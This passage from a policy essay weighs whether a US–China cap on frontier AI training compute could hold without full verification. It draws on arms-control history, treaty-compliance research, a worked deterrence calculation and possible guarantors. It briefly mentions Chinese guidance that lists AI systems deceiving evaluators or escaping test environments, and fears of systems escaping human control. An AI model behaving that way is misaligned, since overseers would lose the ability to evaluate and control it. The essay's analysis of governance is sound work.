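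4. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, then test whether the work followed the rules.
5. The other country learns the result but never sees the data.

The fingerprints could come from features already in some leading chips or from new devices on the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips after only several months of concentrated work. New features inside the chips would take several years, partly because manufacturers would have to produce enough new chips to replace the old ones. Proving that an advanced chip contains nothing hidden is also almost impossible without destroying the chip.

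Research in 2026 has added detail but left the main gaps open. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to capture the traffic of a whole AI cluster, but gives only a schematic design and does not address hidden chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments can already monitor power use, study trade data, inspect buildings and require cloud companies to report. The tools a treaty most needs, including meters inside chips and ways to prove how a developer trained a model, are still in development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers ways to track chips and enforce limits, but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, as well as consumer graphics chips. Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones.

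Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the subject together. A joint paper published on 24 November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), argues that verification could widen the scope for the two countries to cooperate on cross-border risks. This work is useful preparation, but the five years of serious effort would require governments to pay for hardware and test it in real data centres.

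### How better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement

Even if the research succeeds, it may not make agreement easier. Daley considers a bargain less ambitious than a cap, in which the United States and China would announce any training run above a certain size and let monitors follow it. Each could continue developing AI but would have less reason to fear a surprise.

The data that monitors would need on chips, networks and workloads could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratories work. As AI improves, analysts could extract more from each record, including those collected years before. A country that foresaw this would agree to share less. The other side would then doubt compliance more, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use those doubts to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard would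 require more access, which would again increase the fear of spying. Daley argues that better monitoring technology can therefore leave the two countries with fewer deals that both would accept.

Daley calls his main remedy *filterability*. The inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and independent experts should test how much someone could learn by combining many reports. He also wants American and Chinese experts to test equipment together before their governments commit to positions. Scientists from many countries did this for the nuclear test ban, but they took two decades, and AI changes much faster. Daley expects these steps to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

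The argument is plausible but untested, since no country has yet monitored another's AI laboratories by agreement. Coe and Vaynman's history supports its claim about spying. But better satellites helped make SALT I possible, so Daley's warning applies mainly to methods that need the inspected country's cooperation. If the neutral data centre worked as Harack and colleagues hope, it would release only a verdict, which would weaken the cycle at the start. Daley thinks no one has shown that such a filter could withstand a hostile state.

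Detection also has to be fast, because once the developer of a banned model has finished training and copied it, discovering the run is too late to prevent anything. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed by both sides in advance.

### Whether to sign with a rival

Many Americans who oppose a limit on frontier AI believe their country is winning. According to CBS News, Trump said after the September summit that the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". On this view, an American president who signed a cap would give up a real advantage for a Chinese promise. Dodge reaches the same conclusion by complaining that democracies keep treaties while authoritarian governments take advantage of them.

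Supporters of a limit can reply that the lead is smaller than Trump believes and may not last. Finke puts it at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would let China catch up in around six. A cap on both countries would protect more of the lead than American restraint alone. And if nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing. This point will not persuade anyone who expects the winner to stay in control, and much of the dispute is over that question. The critics have a stronger case on timing, because Harack and colleagues judge that the United States could not verify a cap today, though that is also a reason to begin the technical work on verification.

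The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article from September 2026, adds that competition discourages companies as well as countries from slowing down. A laboratory that delays a product for safety may lose customers and investors to a rival. The article predicts that the two governments will cooperate on reporting incidents, which doesn't require either to slow down.

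China has equally good reasons to want proof. Under a cap, it would have to stop while it was behind and still subject to American chip controls. An American president could abandon the agreement, or a private laboratory could break it without telling Washington. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* notes that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. So Beijing would be relying on a promise about companies that the American government does not fully monitor.

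Washington could make a similar complaint. In The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that the rules give no independent evaluator continuing access while a company develops a model. China's latest safety guidance lists some risks that worry American researchers, including systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape test environments. The two governments may therefore share some fears, but neither could currently prove to the other that its laboratories were respecting a limit.

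A government that insists on full proof before making any agreement may wait for years. The incident channel requires much less proof. It would give officials some practice in judging whether the other side's reports were honest, though it would not enforce a cap.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a cap does not require trust, because it would rest on inspections, each country's own intelligence and the threat of force. Rivals have made such agreements before. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led governments to cooperate fairly quickly, and suggest that an AI disaster or near miss could do the same. Daley answers that verification cannot create a common interest where none exists. A country that expects a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI has little reason to accept monitoring, however reliable.

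A crisis might change that country's position, but inspectors and equipment would still take time to put in place. Lee and Hedlin report that the main US federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models last year, and British developers released one.

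## The conditions under which these designs held, applied to frontier AI

The eight historical cases show that an agreement without inspectors can hold or fail, but they are too few to show how often each happens or whether a guarantor usually helps. Political scientists have studied these questions in larger samples of treaties, peace settlements and ceasefires. Their findings mostly favour guarantors and strong agreements, but they rarely separate the effect of a guarantor's promise from that of the monitoring that tends to come with it. Together, the cases and these studies give some idea of what a cap on training compute would need.

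### Evidence from larger samples

Arms control agreements often have no oversight. At a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used an Uppsala University database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight (*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026). At the highest level, an independent body has the right to check compliance. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight at all.

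Wan and colleagues call such agreements fragile, but they do not report how often states broke agreements at each level of oversight, so their count cannot show whether oversight made a difference. They also list SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although SALT I relied on satellites. Their count does show that governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Most officials who might negotiate one on AI have therefore probably never done so before.

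The best-known evidence on guarantors comes from civil wars. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, examined 41 that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides negotiated seriously in 17 of them, with these results:

| | Settlement lasted at least five years | No lasting settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantor | 6 | 0 |
| No guarantor | 2 | 9 |

Walter explains the difference by whether each side keeps its army. States that make peace keep theirs, so they can usually defend themselves if betrayed. The sides in a civil war have to merge their forces. Once they disarm, they can neither punish cheating nor survive an attack, and both know this before they sign. The two settlements that lasted without a guarantor were in Colombia and Yemen, where neither side had an organised army to give up.

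Under a compute cap, the United States and China would keep their armed forces and data centres. By Walter's reasoning, they should therefore need a guarantor less than rebels do, unless one of them could gain an advantage by cheating that ordinary weapons could not offset.

She counts only six successes, and one is doubtful. She includes the Lebanese settlement of 1976, but most historians date that war from 1975 to 1990. In five of the six cases the guarantor also sent soldiers, from about a thousand in Nicaragua to 30,000 in Lebanon. In the sixth, Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, gave only a promise, but the southern rebels also obtained a regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command.

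Guarantors may also choose conflicts that were ending anyway. In the later book *Committing to Peace*, Walter looks for signs of this and finds surprisingly few. Walter extends the sample to 1992 and reports that 62 per cent of negotiations led to a signed settlement, but the two sides never carried out almost half of these settlements. But the book's third parties either enforce or verify, so it cannot establish whether a guarantor helps when nobody verifies. Guarantors are only one of four remedies in the later research that *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024) reviews. The others are power-sharing, measures that make cheating on a ceasefire less worthwhile, and broad political reform.

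Ceasefires between states are a closer comparison for the United States and China. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna, 2003) studied how long peace lasted after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. It used hazard analysis to estimate the risk of war resuming at each point, given that peace had lasted until then. The analysis allowed for how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and the two sides' relative strength. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, and helpful measures included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outsiders, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes.

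Fortna's *Peace Time* finds that governments put more work into agreements after the hardest wars, when peace is least likely to last. This counts against the objection that governments write strong agreements when they already intend to keep the peace. If the finding is right, a simple comparison would understate what strong agreements achieve. The evidence on peacekeeping after civil wars is less clear. Of the three earlier studies compared in Fortna's *Does peacekeeping work*, one found that peacekeepers made peace last longer, one did not, and one found this only for some kinds of mission.

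These results also concern breaches that are fairly easy to see, since an army has to cross the ceasefire line to break a ceasefire, but a developer could exceed a compute cap without any visible change outside the building.

### High compliance can mean modest demands

By the 1990s several scholars of international law had concluded that states usually keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, lack of means or unexpected events, and recommended better procedures for resolving disputes. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but doubt this explanation. They imagine a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still plays few wrong notes. The rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

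Downs and colleagues define the *depth* of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their main example, two countries each charge a tariff of 100 per cent unless they agree to lower it. To deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, each needs to threaten only two rounds of higher tariffs. As the cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

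They find the same pattern in real agreements. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number, and SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. In a later sample of environmental treaties, the correlation between depth and the extent of enforcement was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match.

The Washington Naval Treaty is a harder case for them. They call it the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems, and quote a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, responded weakly to those it knew about. But their examples include the battleship *Yamato*, which Japan began after the limits had expired. The treaty made the three largest navies destroy ships they had already paid for, and its main limits lasted until the end of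 1936 even though it set no formal penalty for violations.

Their warning applies to the American and Chinese pledges on AI. If neither country automates the decision to use nuclear weapons, that will be welcome, but it will be very weak evidence that either would keep to a limit on training.

### The cases compared

For each historical case, the following table compares how quickly the other side could discover a breach with how quickly the violator could benefit from it.

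| Case | Visibility of a breach | Detection lag | Breakout time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922–1936 | New battleships obvious, excess weight hard to see | Months for a new ship, six years for one cruiser's weight | About three years | Main limits held until they expired |
| Biological weapons ban, from 1975 | Hidden in civilian industry | 14½ years | Months | Large Soviet programme until 1992 |
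| Nuclear test pause, 1958–1961 | Large tests obvious, preparations hidden | Hours for a test, seven weeks for the decision | Under two months to the first test | Ended after almost three years |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–1992 | Stored warheads hidden | Still uncertain | Weeks or less for stored warheads | Thousands destroyed, but Russia kept an unknown number |
| Sinai, from 1974 | Tanks in open desert | Minutes to ten days | Days | Has held for more than four decades |
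| Afghanistan, 1988 | Arms supplies widely known | Almost none | Almost none, as the arms were already flowing | Soviet troops left, but the war continued |
| Gaza, from 2025 | Troops obvious, stored weapons hidden | Hours for an attack, unknown for weapons | Days for Israel, much longer for Hamas | No full-scale war, but later stages have not begun |
| Ukraine, from 1994 | Invasion obvious | Almost none | Less than three weeks to annex Crimea | Warheads removed, but Russia attacked in 2014 and 2022 |

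The next table covers what the two sides wanted, how easily they could undo their concessions and who stood behind the agreement.

| Case | Shared interest in restraint | Reversibility | Guarantor's stake and duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | Strong at first, weak in Japan after 1931 | Slow for all | None |
| Biological weapons ban | Strong in Washington, weak in Moscow | Months to years | None |
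| Nuclear test pause | Weak | Weeks to months | None |
| Nuclear withdrawals | Strong | Quick for stored warheads, slow for destroyed ones | None |
| Sinai | Strong | Easy for Egypt, hard for Israel | High American stake, but Washington chose its own response |
| Afghanistan | Only in the Soviet departure | Easy for arms supplies, costly for troops | Each guarantor armed one side, and neither had a duty to act |
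| Gaza | Mostly in the first stage | Easy for Israel, slow for Hamas | Guarantors close to one side or the other, with no defined duty |
| Ukraine | In removing the warheads, but not in protecting Ukraine | Easy for Russia, very hard for Ukraine | Russia was itself a signatory, and the others owed only consultation |

The entries are judgements, and some summarise a long dispute in a few words. For example, "strong" interest in Sinai means that both governments wanted peace on the agreed terms, though Israel would have preferred to keep part of the land.

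### Four conditions and their exceptions

The cases suggest four conditions under which an agreement without full verification might hold:

1. Breaches are visible, or take a long time to pay off.
2. Each side wants most of the restraint anyway.
3. The stages match, and each side can reverse its own steps if the other cheats.
4. The guarantor can act, must act and is not the likely violator.

Visibility was neither sufficient nor necessary for these agreements to hold. In Afghanistan and Ukraine, everyone could see the breach, but no powerful state had promised to punish it. The United States and Russia destroyed thousands of warheads that outsiders could not count. The detection lag is more informative when compared with the breakout time. Rival navies could learn of a new battleship years before it was ready to fight, whereas the Soviet Union could have made large quantities of anthrax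 long before foreign governments were sure of its programme.

The second condition fits the cases best. Where both sides were glad to stop, as with nuclear artillery in 1991, they did most of what they had promised with little outside help. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also think a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to restrict it, and note that many successful bans cover weapons of little use. But they cite chemical weapons as an exception. Gas is clearly useful even when it kills nobody, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks. Most states have still refrained from using it, partly because they expected the enemy to reply in kind.

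A government can also misjudge what its rival wants, as the United States did with biological weapons, and a shared interest can fade, as it did in Japan after 1931. Downs and colleagues would object that an agreement achieves little if both sides would have shown restraint anyway. Sinai is the best counterexample, because Israel gave up land and oil fields it valued, though American monitors and aid helped it do so.

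The evidence for matched stages comes mainly from Sinai and from Ukraine's exchange of warheads for reactor fuel. The exchange finished on schedule because either side could stop its deliveries. Gaza's roadmap also matches each step with another, but this has not helped because neither side will go first.

Reversibility protects the side that keeps its word, but it also makes cheating easy. The test pause was almost completely reversible, and the Soviet Union reversed it in less than two months. The most durable part of the 1991 pledges was the part that nobody could easily undo. A better condition than reversibility would be that both sides' steps are about equally hard to reverse, and that neither side runs out of things to withhold before the other's promises fall due, as Ukraine did in 1996.

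No guarantor in the tables had a firm duty to fight, so we cannot tell from them whether such a duty helps. The Locarno treaties gave Britain one and required Germany to keep the Rhineland free of soldiers. German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, and Britain did not send its army. In Sinai the United States had no such duty, but it had a strong interest in the peace and supplied both sides. A guarantor's interest in the peace and its influence over both parties seem to matter more than the wording of its promise. The rest of the fourth condition has better support, since Russia's signature gave Ukraine no protection once Russia became the attacker.

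Scharre and Lamberth add that agreements work better when few countries have to join and when the line between permitted and forbidden is clear. The US–Soviet treaties had complicated rules, but only two governments had to follow them. A cap on frontier AI would have the same advantage at first, since two countries matter most. For autonomous weapons, Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states write rules without waiting for the great powers, as 111 states did with the cluster munitions treaty, which the United States, Russia and China did not sign. But a compute cap would restrain very little without the United States and China.

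### How a US–China compute cap measures up

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the compute used in any single training run but admitted no inspectors. Each could see the other building a large data centre, but could not tell whether the computers inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. SALT I left a similar gap in what each side could see of the other's warheads. Both countries also have large data centres already, so either could break the cap without building a new one.

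The shared interest is uncertain. Both governments have said that people should stay in control of AI, and some officials in each probably fear that a very capable system could escape that control. But a cap would require them to stop work on which their companies are spending enormous sums. In Downs and colleagues' terms, this would be a very deep agreement, and it would need stronger enforcement than a promise about nuclear launches.

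The two countries would also start with unequal computing power. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an AI safety forum for governments and companies, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent. An identical cap on training runs would leave the United States with about five times as much computing power for everything else, including permitted research. It would also prevent more American capacity from being used for the work its owners bought it to do. Each government could therefore claim that it was giving up more.

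Neither country would have to destroy anything, and either could resume large training runs at any time. In this respect the cap would be much more like the test pause than the scrapping of battleships. The United States could match a sudden Chinese expansion, but China has far fewer chips and could not match an American one.

Scharre and Lamberth warn that rules on a new technology are more likely to succeed when they address a weapon's purpose than when they depend on technical details that may change. A compute cap depends on such a detail. A limit expressed as a number of operations is clear when governments sign it, but better training methods would weaken it every year.

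### A worked example

The inequality set out earlier helps to show how much depends on speed. Cheating pays when

*g* × *D* > *p* × (*L* + *q* × *G*)

The left side is the gain from cheating, with *D* as the detection lag in months, and the right side is the expected loss.

The figures that Finke uses for the American lead (seven months) and for building a frontier data centre (four months at the fastest so far, twelve for the fastest planned one of gigawatt size) help to set the scale. They are 2026 estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The example measures gains and losses in months of progress at the present pace and takes China as the tempted side:

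- *g* is 1, so a month of secret training beyond the cap is worth a month of progress.
- *p* is 0.8, so the United States would discover four breaches in five.
- *L* is 7, because the United States would resume large training runs and could reopen the gap that the cap had allowed China to close.
- *G* is also 7, and *q* is 0.5, so a guarantor threatens a penalty of the same size and carries it out half the time.

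Only the seven-month gap and the building times come from data, and the other values are illustrative. Without a guarantor, the expected loss is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 months. With one, it is 0.8 × (7 + 3.5) = 8.4 months.

| | Gain from cheating | Pays without a guarantor? | Pays with a guarantor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month lag | 2 | No | No |
| Twelve-month lag | 12 | Yes | Yes |

Adding a guarantor doesn't change whether China has reason to cheat in either case. If the United States discovers breaches within two months, China has no reason to cheat even without a guarantor. If discovery takes a year, China gains 12 months by cheating, and even a guarantor that was certain to act would raise its expected loss only to 11.2 months. A guarantor that acts half the time makes a difference only when discovery takes between 5.6 and 8.4 months. To deter cheating when discovery takes a year, that guarantor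 would have to threaten a penalty of more than 16 months, over twice the present gap between the two countries.

Other assumptions can change the result. The next table shows the effect of changing one at a time. Cheating is worthwhile wherever the gain exceeds the expected loss.

| Assumption | Gain at two months | Gain at twelve months | Expected loss without a guarantor | Expected loss with a guarantor |
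|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2 | 12 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| The cheat must first build a data centre in four months | 0 | 8 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| The hidden cluster is small, so *g* is 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| AI speeds up research, so *g* is 3 | 6 | 36 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Discovery is unlikely, so *p* is 0.2 | 2 | 12 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| The other side's response does little harm, so *L* is 2 | 2 | 12 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

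A limit would be much safer if breaking it required building new sites. If construction takes four months and the lag is twelve, the cheat gains eight months, which is more than the expected loss without a guarantor and slightly less than the loss with one. If construction takes a full year, a twelve-month lag gives the cheat nothing. However, both countries could break a cap in the data centres they already have.

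The most worrying change is in *g*. AI companies already use their own systems to write software and run experiments. If a stronger model made research three times as fast, then without a guarantor even a two-month lag would make cheating worthwhile. But a small hidden cluster produces gains too slowly to justify the risk.

A low *L* may describe the United States better than China, because the United States leads and has less to fear from a rival that resumes the race from behind. In the low-*L* row, a guarantor prevents cheating at a two-month lag, when the other side's response alone would not. If so, a guarantor would be most useful for restraining the stronger country, which few states could do.

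The inequality also assumes that someone can still impose a penalty when the breach is discovered. If the secret model gave its owner a decisive military advantage after ten months, the breakout time would be shorter than a twelve-month lag, and both *L* and *G* might fall to almost zero. Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible, or how much training it would take. However, a government that expected to lose control of the model would assign a negative value to *g* and have no reason to cheat. The two sides' beliefs about what AI can do may therefore affect the result more than the penalties in the agreement.

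### Who could guarantee a cap

Walter sets three tests for a credible guarantor. It must have its own interest in the agreement, be willing and able to punish whichever side cheats with military force, and demonstrate its resolve, for example by placing troops where an attack would hit them. No other state passes the second test for a bargain between the United States and China. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to threaten either country, but a threat of nuclear war over a training run would be hard to believe, and the United States would hardly accept Russia as a neutral judge. The UN Security Council could not act against either country because both have a veto.

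The states that supply the chip industry have a different kind of leverage. If a country broke the cap, they could stop deliveries and slow the growth of its computing power without using force. These states include the Netherlands, home of the machine-maker ASML, Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, and Japan and South Korea, whose firms supply materials, equipment and memory.

That penalty would take effect slowly, though. An embargo only stops new chips from arriving, so a violator could finish its training run on the ones already installed. China would also have less to lose from another embargo than the United States, whose companies depend on a steady supply of new chips. American export controls already keep the best chips from China, and the Netherlands does not let it buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

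Chip-making states thus have the most influence over the United States, the country they are least likely to punish. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence. The Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over where they go. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not accept it as a guarantor. In the inequality, *G* might be large for the United States, but *q* would be small. The supplying states might be quite willing to act against China, but most of the penalty is already in force.

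They could make action more likely by committing to it in advance. A law could suspend export licences automatically once a named panel found a breach, so no minister would have to choose to offend the US government during a crisis. A parliament could still repeal the law under pressure, and the panel would need evidence of the breach.

Middle powers may be more useful as monitors. Miailhe suggests that they pool their computing budgets and technical experts, which he thinks would strengthen their claim to take part in verification. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, counts verification, practical support and enforcement as kinds of third-party guarantee. The Americans provided all three in Sinai, but states without American power could still operate a neutral data centre or sit on a joint commission of the kind Fortna found helpful. These roles would mainly increase *p* and reduce *D*,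 and in the worked example a shorter lag has a larger effect than a half-reliable penalty.

Both superpowers would have to agree on the monitors. Coe and Vaynman's doubts about outside inspectors apply here, since most countries with strong AI expertise are American allies. Singapore or Switzerland might be acceptable to both, although neither has much leverage over a superpower that ignores its findings. Dwyer notes that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about, so governments looking for a guarantor have little research to guide them.

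### An unverified first stage

Harack and colleagues estimate that verification of what data centres compute may be five years away. That leaves open whether the two governments could agree on anything useful in the meantime.

The worked example suggests that the parties start with limits that each can check from outside. They could limit the construction of very large new data centres for a year or two, without restricting what existing ones compute. Satellites would probably reveal a forbidden site during construction, before it had produced any gain. The negotiators of 1963 did the same when they banned only the nuclear tests they could reliably detect.

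China would object that a freeze on construction would preserve an American advantage of about five to one, far more unequal than the ratio Japanese naval officers resented. Washington could offer China room to build more, as the naval powers offered Japan a freeze on Pacific bases, but many Americans would see this as helping a rival catch up. A freeze would also harm companies that want data centres to serve ordinary customers.

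Advance notice of large training runs would be easier to negotiate. Neither country would have to delay its research, and officials could check the notices against intelligence and the models that companies later released. But the agreement would be shallow, and a government that announced its training runs honestly for two years might still cheat on a cap.

A provisional arrangement can also become permanent. The 1963 treaty was supposed to lead to a complete test ban, but governments did not sign one for another 33 years. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing verification more than half a century after signing it. In both cases, an incomplete agreement eased some of the pressure for a better one.

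Supporters of a gradual approach often cite the ozone treaties. Miailhe points out that governments signed the Vienna Convention, which had no binding limits, seven weeks before scientists announced the discovery of the ozone hole, and that the binding Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. But Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the protocol mostly confirmed cuts that polluters were already willing to make. AI companies have shown no such willingness to stop large training runs, apart from temporary pauses after accidents.

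An expiry date like the one Finke proposes would help keep the first stage from dragging on. The two governments could agree that the limits would lapse unless each had installed and tested monitoring equipment in a few of its own data centres by a set date. A government that disliked the limits could let the deadline pass, but the other would at least learn this before giving up anything it could not quickly recover.

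If the first stage covered only construction, it would also leave out the most important activity, training more capable models. Both countries could continue this in their existing data centres, where neither can yet see what the other is doing.
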